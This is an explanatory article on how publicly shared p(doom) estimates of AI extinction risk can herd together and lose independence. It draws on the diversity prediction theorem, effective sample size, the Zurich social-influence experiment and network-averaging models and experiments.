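# Herding and loss of independence when AI risk estimates are shared publicly

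## AI risk estimates and why independent judgments matter

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss. AI researchers, company heads, forecasters and journalists share these estimates in surveys, interviews and social media posts, and other people collect and repeat them. Someone who gives a p(doom) today has probably already seen several from other people.

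The usual reason for asking many people instead of one is that they make different mistakes, which partly cancel in the average. How well the mistakes cancel depends on independence, meaning that one person's error gives no information about another's. People who copy each other, or who all rely on the same few arguments, tend to err in the same direction, and a thousand of their answers may hold no more information than five independent ones. But people may also learn something from seeing what others think. Simple arithmetic can partly show whether a group gains or loses when its members see each other's estimates.

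### Who states a p(doom), and where the figures circulate

Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans, and put the chance of this within the next decade above 10%. He was backing Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose resignation post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The same article set Hubinger's figure beside older estimates from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who gave a 10% to 20% chance of extinction, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Hubinger's estimate covers the next decade, Hinton's has no time limit, and Amodei's wording does not mention extinction. A reader who sees three similar numbers within a few lines could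 easily miss these differences and take them for estimates of the same quantity.

AI risk estimates often circulate through compilations. *List of p(doom) values*, from the campaign group PauseAI, places individuals' figures next to the odds of dying in ten pulls of Russian roulette, and warns that people use different definitions and often leave out the time horizon. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart that accompanies a book on extinction risk by William Leiss and Richard Smith, carries a similar warning. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, begins with a 2022 survey in which 48% of 738 conference attendees saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. It then quotes prominent scientists, some of whom give their own numbers. Axios' *Here's how AI could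 kill us all* (2026) explains that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

Surveys ask every respondent the same question. In May and June 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked experts how likely an AI-related catastrophe was that would kill, within five years, more than 10% of the people alive. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave it a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Individual opinions differ much more than those medians. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, at effectively zero.

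These people have no agreed method for arriving at a figure. Hinton told CNN, in remarks that Axios quoted, that anybody who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Someone who has to guess has more reason than usual to look at what others have said.

### Why an average can beat its members

The standard example of a wise crowd is a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence to guess how much an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, analysed the 787 legible cards and reported a middle guess of 1,207 lb against a true weight of 1,198 lb. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to the worksheets and corrected these figures to 1,208 lb and 1,197 lb. The mean of all the guesses exactly matched the corrected true weight. Half the competitors did far worse, with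 a quarter guessing 1,162 lb or less and another quarter 1,236 lb or more.

Some competitors were butchers and farmers who were expert judges of cattle, while others, Galton thought, relied on whatever information they had picked up and their own fancies. All their judgments were "uninfluenced by oratory and the like". Each competitor wrote a guess on a separate card and had little reason to share a good one, because there was a prize to win.

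A mean that lands exactly on the answer owes something to luck. A weaker result holds for every group and every question:

**squared error of the mean = average squared individual error − diversity**

Diversity here is the variance of the estimates around the group's mean. The average squared error of the individual estimates equals this diversity plus the squared error of the mean. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) credits this identity to Krogh and Vedelsby, who published it in 1994 in work on neural networks. In the literature on crowds, it is called Page's diversity prediction theorem. The proof splits each person's error into the difference between their estimate and the group mean and the difference between the group mean and the truth, then squares the errors and averages them. The cross term drops out because differences from a mean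 sum to zero.

If three people estimate 2, 10 and 30 and the true value is 20, their mean is 14, which is off by 6 and has a squared error of 36. The squared errors of the individual estimates are 324, 100 and 100, which average 174.7. Their squared distances from the mean are 144, 16 and 256, which average 138.7. The difference between these two averages is 36, the squared error of the mean.

Suppose the three now see each other's answers and each moves halfway to the mean. Their answers become 8, 12 and 22. Each is closer to the truth than before, and the average squared error has dropped to 70.7. Diversity has dropped by the same amount, to 34.7. The mean is still 14 and its squared error is still 36. An outsider who saw only the second set of answers would find the group in much closer agreement and might well trust it more, although its collective answer has not improved.

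People do not always move toward the mean. They may move toward whoever is most prominent, and then the result depends on who that is:

| What happens | Estimates | Mean | Average squared individual error | Diversity | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No influence | 2, 10, 30 | 14 | 174.7 | 138.7 | 36 |
| All move halfway to the mean | 8, 12, 22 | 14 | 70.7 | 34.7 | 36 |
| All move halfway to the person at 2 | 2, 6, 16 | 8 | 178.7 | 34.7 | 144 |
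| All move halfway to the person at 30 | 16, 20, 30 | 22 | 38.7 | 34.7 | 4 |

Diversity is the same in all three cases of influence, so an observer cannot tell from the narrowing of estimates whether the group got better, got worse or stayed the same. *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2025) gives the general rule that social influence improves the collective answer when it reduces individual error by more than it reduces diversity. Checking this in a real group requires knowing the true value.

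As *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) makes clear, the identity implies only that the mean's squared error never exceeds the average of the individuals' squared errors. The mean can still be far from the truth, and far worse than the best individual estimate. Had the true value been 30, the third person would have been exactly right and the mean off by 16. *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) disputes the idea that the identity gives groups a reason to become more diverse, and the example supports this objection. If the three people had doubled their distances from the mean instead of halving them, diversity would have quadrupled, but the mean would have stayed at 14 and been no more accurate. The identity also holds whether or not the estimates are independent, so high diversity doesn't show that they are independent.

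The arithmetic also applies to probabilities if an outcome is coded as 1 when it happens and 0 when it does not, as Aitchison and colleagues do. The average of several p(doom) figures therefore has a squared error no larger than the average squared error of the individual figures, even if they are all hunches. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and says that combining experts' predictions only turns many baseless numbers into one. That is too strong as a claim about averages, but Shendruk is right on the more important point. Averaging removes only the errors that differ between people, so if nobody has good evidence, or everybody has the same bad evidence, the shared error stays in the average.

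### How many independent estimates a crowd is worth

Statisticians have a measure of how much the common part costs. Suppose that n people estimate something, that their errors are typically of the same size, and that r is the average correlation between the errors of any two of them. An r of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and an r of 1 that everyone makes the same mistake. If each person's error has variance v, the error of their average has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m independent people it would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent estimates:

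**m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)**

With 1,000 people and r = 0.2, the denominator is 200.8, and the crowd counts as about five independent people. Ten people with the same r already count as 3.6, so the other 990 add only 1.4. The effective number never exceeds 1/r, which is 5, however many people join.

The 787 guesses of the weight of Galton's ox had a standard deviation of about 62 lb. If individual errors were typically that large and were independent, the mean guess would typically miss by about 2 lb. With a correlation of 0.2 between errors, it would typically miss by about 28 lb.

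Correlation among experts limits how much a larger group can improve accuracy. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each further source can fall very quickly. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) splits the error of a group of similar experts into a part that shrinks as the group grows and a constant part due to correlation. Taking the median does not remove the limit. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, proved that the median judgment of independent and competent people becomes certain to be right as their number grows without limit. When they allowed for circumstances that mislead everyone together, larger groups were still more reliable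 than small ones, but their reliability typically levelled off below certainty.

Most recent measurements of r come from AI models that judge other models' output, because these judges can grade thousands of items with known answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.36 among 21 judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed.

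In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges of the same model family and 0.34 between judges of different families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding another from a family already on the panel. Aitchison and colleagues found the same in forecasting. They tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five AI models on 113 questions about world events, then measured how much the best team's score fell when a given model was unavailable. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the score most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where 100 is perfect foresight, although it was only the third most accurate model on its own. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. Aitchison and colleagues gave no confidence intervals and are more confident in the ranking of these losses than in their sizes.

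Nobody can compute r for p(doom) this way, because that would require many similar questions with known answers. The spread of the published figures can't be used instead, because an error that everybody shares moves all the estimates together without changing the distances between them. Estimates that range from near zero to 99% could equally come from people thinking independently or from two camps that each share a set of assumptions. Field found something like the second pattern in a survey of 111 AI experts, whose beliefs clustered around a view of AI as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Field measured beliefs rather than errors, so the finding doesn't settle whether errors are correlated within each camp. If they are, a further hundred respondents from either camp would add very little, and it would be sensible to average within the camps before combining them. *Dealing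 with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* derives this procedure for polarised experts whose clusters are independent of each other.

### Four reasons why estimates agree

Suppose five researchers each estimate the risk at 10%. How much weight to give their agreement depends on how they reached their estimates, which readers cannot tell from the numbers alone.

People who give similar risk estimates may all have relied on the same evidence, even if none of them has seen another's figure. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes getting a copy of Yudkowsky and Soares's book from another mathematician at a conference dinner and finishing it within 24 hours. He warns that his essay repeats many of the book's arguments, and that even the thoughts that seem original are probably "standard thoughts that have been had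 by many other people". If a hundred careful readers of that book arrive at similar probabilities, they have checked its reasoning a hundred times, which is worth something, but treating their estimates as a hundred separate pieces of evidence is double counting. If the book is wrong on a point that readers cannot easily check, most of them will be wrong too.

Researchers may have learned from each other. A researcher who privately thinks 3% and finds that four well-informed colleagues say 10% has a good reason to move up. The researcher's own impression is the probability reached from the arguments alone, while the overall view also gives weight to what others believe. The overall view may well be the better guide for the researcher's own decisions, but the impression is more useful in a poll, because the poll already includes the colleagues' opinions and the overall view would count them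 again. Gowers describes the first stage of such learning when he says he looked harder at extinction risk partly because he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with his more relaxed attitude.

Anchoring shifts a person's numerical answer toward a number they saw beforehand, even when that number carries no information. Someone who has just read "10%" in a headline may start from there and adjust too little, without considering whether the source knew better. Their private belief changes, as it would if they had learned something, but they have gained no knowledge and may not notice the change.

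Some of the five may also not want to stand out. A researcher who believes 40%, or 0.1%, may say 10% because an outlying figure invites ridicule or awkward questions. The private estimate stays the same, but the information behind it never reaches the poll. Which figures count as outlying depends on the group. Gowers remarks that a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme position in some circles. Concern for reputation can also lead people to give more extreme figures. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that people also make forecasts to attract attention or build a name, and a forecaster with those motives may do better with a startling number than with a common one.

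Herding means moving a stated estimate toward other people's, whether from learning or from a wish not to stand out. Any of the four processes can raise r, but they call for different remedies. Anonymous answers would help people who fear standing out, but not those who have already anchored on a headline. A survey that reached people before they saw any figures would prevent anchoring, herding and learning, though its respondents might still have read the same book. Dietrich and List list communication, shared evidence and shared conditions as ordinary reasons that judgments are not independent, and regard full independence as unrealistic for real groups. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) notes that people who can see others' predictions make more positively correlated ones, and that the crowd can perform worse.

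### Why an extinction forecast can hardly be scored

As Harford summarises it, the psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by tying each forecast to something measurable, then setting a deadline and waiting. Waiting doesn't work for forecasts of human extinction, because if extinction happens, nobody will be left to score them.

If humanity survives, scores for extinction forecasts are weak evidence of who judged the risk better. Suppose two people put the chance of extinction by some date at 2% and 10%. The Brier score, a common way to score probabilities, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. If humanity survives to that date, the first person scores 0.0004 and the second 0.01. The first person would score better even if 10% had been the better reading of the evidence, because survivors only see the outcome that favours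 low estimates. Survival had a 98% chance under the first estimate and a 90% chance under the second, so it shifts the odds towards the first by a factor of only 1.09.

Researchers therefore look for smaller, observable events. Tetlock is part of a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI-caused disasters ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of 10% of the world's population. Harford sees the advantage in the lower end of that range, where losses may occur and may tell us something about the larger risks. LEAP similarly asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, and the median superforecaster, a person with a record of high accuracy in tournaments on short-run questions, gave 70%. The outcome will eventually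 show who judged moderate disasters well, but concluding that the same people judge extinction well requires a further assumption.

The effect of sharing estimates on accuracy raises the same difficulty. To find out whether a group became more accurate after its members saw each other's answers, a researcher has to compare those answers with the truth. The evidence therefore has to come from questions whose answers can be checked, such as the weight of an ox, the length of a border or the result of next month's election. Researchers can still measure whether sharing changes people's estimates of AI risk without knowing the outcome. For example, they can show one randomly chosen half of a group a p(doom) of 5% and the other half one of 50%, ask everyone for their own, and measure the gap between the halves.

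## How seeing others' answers narrows a crowd's estimates

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known experiment on what happens when members of a crowd see each other's answers. The researchers seated 144 ETH Zurich students in groups of twelve, each student alone in a cubicle with a computer, and asked them six questions about Switzerland. These covered the country's population density, the length of its border with Italy, how many inhabitants Zurich gained in 2006, and how many murders, rapes and assaults the Swiss authorities registered that year. The questions were hard, but students could make an educated guess. A student gave five answers in a row that were all within 10% of the truth in only 13 of 864 cases.

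Students answered each question five times. In the no-information condition, they saw only their own previous answer between rounds. In the average condition, they also saw the arithmetic mean of the group's twelve answers from the previous round. In the full-information condition, they saw a graph of everyone's answers in all earlier rounds and a list of the latest ones. Every group answered two questions under each condition, so each condition covered 24 combinations of group and question.

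In each round, students earned 1.40 Swiss francs for an answer within 10% of the truth, 0.70 for one within 20% and 0.35 for one within 40%. They learned the correct answer and their earnings only after the fifth round. They earned nothing extra for agreeing with the group, misleading it or beating it, so those who moved toward the others' answers were probably trying to be right.

Estimates may have narrowed even before students saw anyone else's answers. First answers seemed less spread out in the two conditions where other students would learn something about those answers, mainly on the crime questions. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that students may have felt uneasy about giving an answer far from everyone else's. They did not test this explanation, but if it is correct, the prospect of sharing is enough to narrow estimates.

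### Three changes in the groups' answers

When students saw others' answers, the diversity of the group's answers fell sharply, but the group's average did not get significantly closer to the truth. Lorenz and colleagues call this combination the "social influence effect". When students did not see others' answers, the group's diversity and the error of its average hardly changed.

Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2013), in *Quantifying the effects of social influence*, measured how strongly students responded in the average condition. For each question, they compared about 190 changes of answer with the student's distance from the displayed mean. Students who were further from the mean moved more toward it, by 27% to 97% of the distance across the six questions. This kind of regression gives extreme guesses a lot of weight, so the 97% may not describe a typical student.

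Seeing others' answers also left the truth farther from the middle of the group's answers. Lorenz and colleagues sorted each group's twelve answers and scored the group by how close to the middle of the list the truth fell. A group scores 6 if the truth lies between the sixth and seventh answers, 5 if it takes the middle four answers to enclose it, and 0 if it is outside the range. Groups that saw others' answers scored about one point lower than groups that did not, so a range had to include about one more answer at each end to contain the truth. Lorenz and colleagues call this the "range reduction effect", and it was larger in the average condition than in the full-information condition.

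Students also rated their certainty from 1 to 6 after their first and last answers. In what is called the "confidence effect", their certainty rose significantly more when they had seen others' answers than when they had not, although the groups' averages had not become significantly more accurate. Lorenz and colleagues think the students took the convergence of their answers as a sign that they were right. The students could not have copied each other's certainty, because nobody saw anyone else's rating.

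### Which average counts as the crowd's answer

These results depend on how a group's twelve answers become one. Lorenz and colleagues compared three methods on all the first answers, before anyone had seen anything:

| Question | True value | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inhabitants per square kilometre | 184 | 2,644 | 132 | 130 |
| Border with Italy, km | 734 | 1,959 | 338 | 300 |
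| New inhabitants of Zurich | 10,067 | 26,773 | 8,178 | 10,000 |
| Murders | 198 | 838 | 174 | 170 |
| Rapes | 639 | 1,017 | 285 | 250 |
| Assaults | 9,272 | 135,051 | 6,039 | 4,000 |

The arithmetic mean was too high on every question, because most students guessed low and a few guessed extremely high. It was closer to the truth than an individual's first answer in only 21.3% of cases, so by that measure the crowd was not wise to begin with. The geometric mean is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the answers and converting back, so a guess of half the true value counts as just as wrong as a guess of double. On the logarithmic scale, the average was closer to the truth than an individual's first answer in 77.1% of cases. Lorenz and colleagues used this scale to measure diversity and collective error.

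They chose it after finding that the ordinary mean did badly, and they acknowledge that having many possible averages leaves room for "tuning". But the choice suits this kind of data. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, first answers to 84% of 32 questions were compatible with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve.

Whether seeing others' answers appears to improve a crowd's estimate can depend on which average is used. Suppose three people guess 100, 200 and 1,200. Their arithmetic mean is 500, their geometric mean 288 and their median 200. They see the arithmetic mean and each moves halfway toward it, to 300, 350 and 850. The arithmetic mean is still 500, so its error is unchanged whatever the true value, but the geometric mean has risen to 447 and the median to 350. If the true value is 400, both are now more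 accurate. If it is 250, both are less accurate, and the true value is now below all three guesses, whereas before it was between two of them.

Something similar happened in Zurich. Students in the average condition saw the arithmetic mean, which was usually far above most of their answers, and the geometric mean of their first answers was below the truth on all six questions. Moving toward the displayed number therefore tended to bring the geometric mean closer to the truth. Lorenz and colleagues report in a footnote that collective error declined slightly under social influence, especially in the average condition, and that their significance tests partly support this. They attribute the decline to this upward drift. The decline is poor evidence that the students pooled their knowledge, because a different display could have removed it. The drift may also help explain why the truth's position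 shifted furthest toward the edge of the range of answers in the same condition, since low guesses that rise past the true value leave fewer answers below it.

The original paper supports only the claim that the groups converged a great deal and became at best slightly more accurate. Later accounts often make the result sound worse. The journalist Jonah Lehrer, quoted in National Geographic's *Knowledgeable individuals protect the wisdom of crowds*, wrote that "each round led to worse guesses". Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012) also say in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* that the groups' distance from the truth increased, even though Schweitzer co-wrote the original paper.

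### Farrell's objection

A few months later, the psychologist Simon Farrell published a critical letter in the same journal, *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd* (2011). He looked at the students individually and found that those who saw others' answers ended up closer to the truth and earned more money, so their greater confidence had some basis.

Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, accept that individuals improved, but note that this had to happen because of the identity between error and diversity. If the group's average stays equally wrong while its members move closer together, the average member must get closer to the truth. Their concern was with an outsider who asks twelve people for advice because twelve independent answers are better than one. After five rounds of sharing, the outsider still gets twelve answers, but the other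 eleven add much less to any one of them. The outsider may also assume that the truth lies between the answers when it no longer does. Rauhut and colleagues call this "collective tunnel vision".

They reply that higher earnings cannot have made the students more confident, because the students rated their certainty before learning what they had earned. This does not fully answer Farrell, because a student who moves from an extreme guess toward the average of twelve people has good reason to feel more certain, even without knowing the earnings. The students rated their certainty in their own answers, and those answers had on average become more accurate. The experiment does not show whether their certainty rose too much, because a rating of 4 out of 6 does not correspond to any particular error. But it does show that a group's members can become more confident while their combined answer hardly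 improves, which makes their confidence a poor guide for the outsider.

*Modelling influence and opinion evolution in online collective behaviour* (2015) reports the same difference between individuals and groups in a later online experiment. Groups of six people estimated proportions over three rounds. The median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then 9.8 on a scale of 0 to 100, but the groups' mean answers did not consistently become more accurate.

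### A model in which the starting point decides

Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer built a simple mathematical model of the average condition to find out when sharing helps. Each simulated person starts with an answer x₀ and changes the current answer x according to two pulls and a little random noise:

**rate of change of x = α(group mean − x) + β(x₀ − x) + noise**

Here α is the strength of social influence, and β is the person's conviction, or attachment to their first answer. Without the noise, a person's answer stops moving when the two pulls cancel, α/(α + β) of the way from the first answer to the mean. If α and β are equal, everyone ends up halfway to the mean, like the three people who guessed 100, 200 and 1,200. The arithmetic mean doesn't change, and the variance of the answers falls to a quarter of its original value.

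The geometric mean always rises in this model. It starts below the arithmetic mean, and the gap closes as the answers converge. Whether the rise is good depends on where the truth is, and Mavrodiev and colleagues simulated groups of 100 with three different starting points:

| Geometric mean at the start | What social influence does |
|---|---|
| About 60% too low | Reduces the error at almost any strength |
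| About 10% too low | Reduces the error when weak, increases it when strong |
| About 15% too high | Increases the error at any strength |

The size of the rise depends on how much the group's estimates differ at the start. With the spread used in these simulations, the arithmetic mean is about 40% to 50% above the geometric mean, and the geometric mean can't rise past it. A group that starts 60% too low can therefore get closer to the truth but never reach it, while one that starts 10% too low can reach the truth and then drift past it. More initial diversity widens the gap between the two means, so the same amount of influence moves the group further, whether toward the truth or away from it.

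Mavrodiev and colleagues conclude that it makes little sense to ask whether social influence is good or bad for crowds in general. In their model, nobody learns anything about the truth from anyone else, so influence helps only when it happens to move estimates closer to the truth. The model also assumes that everyone holds to their first answer equally firmly, however accurate it is. Real groups may differ on both points. Still, evidence from experiments also supports the idea that the starting point matters. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments and found that the effect of influence depended on how skewed the first answers were.

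The Zurich groups' first answers, pooled by question, were between 12% and 55% too low. The model therefore implies that mild influence should have reduced their error. This fits the slight decline in error that Lorenz and colleagues reported better than the increase that the 2012 paper attributes to them.

Two later papers extended the model. Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2020), in *The ambiguous role of social influence on the wisdom of crowds*, derived formulas for the final error and diversity. Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2020), in *Enhanced or distorted wisdom of crowds*, simulated people who see every individual answer and give more weight to those near their own. Diversity then fell drastically even when conviction was strong, and accuracy improved or worsened by more than when people saw only the average. The results from the Zurich students don't fully support this, since the truth ended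 up further from the centre of their answers when they saw only the average. In every version of the model, predicting whether sharing will help requires knowing how far the group's first average was from the truth and in which direction, which means already knowing the answer.

### Reading a tight cluster of AI risk estimates

Suppose five researchers who know each other's views put p(doom) at 8%, 9%, 10%, 11% and 12%. A reader might conclude that the right figure is between 8% and 12% and that the experts are fairly sure of it. The range effect is a reason to doubt the first conclusion. If the five began at 1%, 2%, 10%, 20% and 40% and then converged, the narrow range reflects how much they influenced each other and gives little indication of how wrong they could be. The original range would have been a better guide to the uncertainty.

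Nobody could compute the Zurich score for these five, because no reference source gives the probability that the evidence supports. Researchers who agree on a wrong p(doom) may therefore never discover the error, whereas the students learned after the fifth round that they had agreed on a wrong number.

If all five say they have become more certain since comparing notes, a reader who takes that certainty as further evidence may be counting their agreement twice, because the agreement may have produced the certainty. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes the same danger for crowds that start out biased, whose answers bunch more tightly around the biased value and give an impression of agreement.

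The summary people see also affects how their estimates change. If five people give estimates of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 90%, the mean is 21.6% and the median is 5%. If they see the mean in a headline and each moves halfway toward it, the median rises to 13.3%, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. If they see the median instead and each moves halfway toward it, the median stays at 5% and the mean falls to 13.3%. A later survey could show a rise in concern in the first case and a fall in the second.

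It is uncertain how far the Zurich results apply to AI researchers. The students had no expertise to defend and saw only numbers from anonymous peers. Lorenz and colleagues deliberately left out authority, competition and group pressure, which may all affect people when a Nobel laureate states a p(doom) on television. They found less harm on easier questions and among people who were more confident in their answers, but estimating AI risk is hard. They expected more herding on questions without a known answer, but did not test that.

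Published p(doom) figures overall vary too widely to be mistaken for a tight cluster. Estimates from a single laboratory, survey panel or circle of colleagues are easier to misread, because the members often hear each other's numbers and an outsider sees only their final estimates.

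## When seeing others' answers makes a crowd more accurate

In the Zurich experiment, everyone in a group had the same audience, but a few people's public estimates of AI risk reach millions of readers, while most people's reach a handful of colleagues. Later studies found that seeing others' answers can improve a crowd's answer. Whether it does depends on who listens to whom, who changes their mind, and where the first answers lie relative to the truth.

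### How repeated averaging gives people unequal weight

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model of how people who keep talking to each other come to agree. Each person starts with an estimate of their own. In every round, each person replaces it with a weighted average of their own current estimate and those of the people they listen to. If Tᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j, and x₁ to xₙ are everyone's current estimates, then

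**new estimate of i = Tᵢ₁x₁ + Tᵢ₂x₂ + … + Tᵢₙxₙ**

Each person's weights add up to 1 and stay the same in every round. People in this model are naïve because they don't adjust for information that reaches them again by another route.

The estimates converge on a single value as long as everyone hears everyone else at least indirectly and gives some weight to their own estimate. Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, explain why. Somebody with the lowest estimate must be listening to somebody with a higher one, and somebody with the highest to somebody with a lower one, so the gap between the extremes closes over time. The final value is a weighted average of the first estimates. If sⱼ is the weight of person j's first estimate in it, then

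**sⱼ = T₁ⱼs₁ + T₂ⱼs₂ + … + Tₙⱼsₙ**

A person's influence is therefore the total attention they get, weighted by each listener's own influence. One influential listener can matter more than ten whom nobody else hears. Golub and Jackson compare this to the way Google ranks websites.

Suppose five researchers put p(doom) at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 52%. The median is 5% and the mean is 14%. If each researcher then gives equal weight to all five estimates, they will all be at 14% after one round, and four of the five will have raised their estimates.

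Now suppose the researcher at 52% is the hub of a star, so the other four hear only this researcher, who hears all of them. Everyone keeps half the weight on their own estimate. The four outer researchers give the other half to the hub, and the hub gives an eighth to each of them. After one round, the outer four are at 26.5%, 27%, 28.5% and 31%, and the hub is at 28.25%, which everyone eventually reaches. The hub's first estimate has a weight of one half in that result, and would have the same weight with a thousand people around the hub.

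The result also depends on whether people average probabilities or log-odds. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are 52 to 48 for an event with a probability of 52%. On this scale the step from 1% to 2% is about as large as the step from 10% to 18%, so one high estimate raises the average much less than it would if people averaged probabilities. If the five researchers average their log-odds with equal weights, they arrive at about 6%.

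Stubbornness can increase a person's influence, just as a central position can. When everyone has the same number of contacts and gives them equal attention, a person's final weight is proportional to 1/(1 − w), where w is the weight they keep on their own estimate. Someone who keeps 90% of the weight on their own estimate has five times the influence of someone who keeps 50%, because their estimate changes little while the others keep moving toward it.

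| How the five researchers influence each other | Where they all end up |
|---|---|
| Equal weights, averaging log-odds | 6% |
| Star with the 1% researcher at the hub | 9% |
| Equal weights | 14% |
| Star with the 52% researcher at the hub, averaging log-odds | 16% |
| Star with the 52% researcher at the hub | 28% |
| Equal contacts, but the 52% researcher keeps 90% of the weight on their own estimate and the others keep 50% | 31% |

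The researchers start with the same estimates in every row and learn nothing new about AI, yet the figure they agree on ranges from 6% to 31%.

Golub and Jackson worked out when a large crowd of this kind agrees on the truth. They assumed that the first estimates are independent and right on average. As the crowd grows, its final estimate then converges to the truth if and only if the most influential person's weight shrinks to zero. Otherwise that person's error stays in the result, however many others join. A small group's errors can also persist if everyone gives the group's estimates some weight, even indirectly. Golub and Jackson also found that how quickly a crowd reaches agreement has no bearing on its accuracy.

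### An experiment with even networks and stars

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested these ideas on 1,360 people recruited online. They put 520 people into 13 even networks of 40, where each person was linked to four others. Another 520 went into 13 star networks of 40, where one randomly chosen person was linked to all the others. The remaining 320 formed eight control groups.

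Participants looked at a picture and estimated, for example, the number of candies in a jar, the calories in a meal or the percentage of people in a crowd who wore hats. They earned more money for more accurate answers. They answered once alone and then revised twice. Before each revision, those in the networks saw the average of their contacts' latest answers, while those in the control groups saw nothing. The screen looked the same in both kinds of network, so nobody knew whether they were at a hub.

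In the even networks, the standard deviation of the answers fell by 43%, about what one would expect from the Zurich study. But the groups also became more accurate. The average individual error fell by 23%, the error of the group's median by 12% and the error of its mean by 10%. Extra time to think does not explain the gain, because in the control groups the standard deviation and the individual error each fell by only 3%, and neither the mean nor the median changed significantly.

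The star networks converged just as much, with a 42% fall in the standard deviation, but their accuracy did not reliably improve. The error of the mean fell by 43% when the hub's first answer was on the same side of the group's mean as the truth, and rose by 19% when it was on the other side. The further the hub's answer was from the group's mean, the further the mean moved toward it, with a correlation of 0.92.

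Equal averaging leaves the mean unchanged, so it can't explain the improvement in the even networks. Becker, Brackbill and Centola found that people with more accurate first answers revised them less. The correlation between initial error and revision size was 0.41. Some of this is expected, because people far from the truth also tend to be far from their contacts' average and so have further to move. Among people at the same distance from that average, the correlation was still 0.25.

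The earlier guesses of 2, 10 and 30 had a mean of 14, when the truth was 20. If the person who guessed 2, and was off by 18, moves halfway to the mean, while the other two, who were each off by 10, keep their answers, the guesses become 8, 10 and 30. The new mean is 16, which is closer to the truth, even though nobody was told who was right.

The groups in which accurate people held firmest also improved most, with a correlation of −0.71 between the strength of this pattern and the change in the mean's error. Both quantities are calculated from the same answers, so part of the correlation is probably arithmetic. People who did well on one question were hardly more likely to do well on another, with correlations of 0.04 for counts and 0.03 for percentages, so an organiser would have gained almost nothing by choosing the hub for past successes. The accurate people seem to have had some sense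 of when they knew the answer, without being better estimators in general.

The model describes most of what people did. In the first revision, 83.5% of answers fell between the person's own first answer and the contacts' average, and these people gave their own answer 63% of the weight on average. But 9% moved away from the contacts' average, and 7.5% moved past it.

The gain in the mean also varied across questions. The error fell by 0.06 to 0.16 standard deviations in all seven trials with percentages, but by more than 0.01 in only two of the six trials with counts. The result for percentages may not carry over to p(doom), although it is also a percentage, because the seven trials used only five pictures and all the participants could see the crowd whose hats they were trying to count.

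Becker (2018), whose dissertation *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* includes the experiment, argues that the Zurich study missed this improvement because its groups were too small and too few. That is plausible for an effect of about 10%, but a later experiment with more people did not show the improvement either.

### A larger experiment without the gain

Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, preregistered their hypotheses and recruited 4,000 people in 200 groups of 20. Each group answered a single question. In half of the groups, people saw a list of everyone's answers and the average, and revised their own answers four times. In the other half, they discussed the question in a chat room for three minutes and then answered again.

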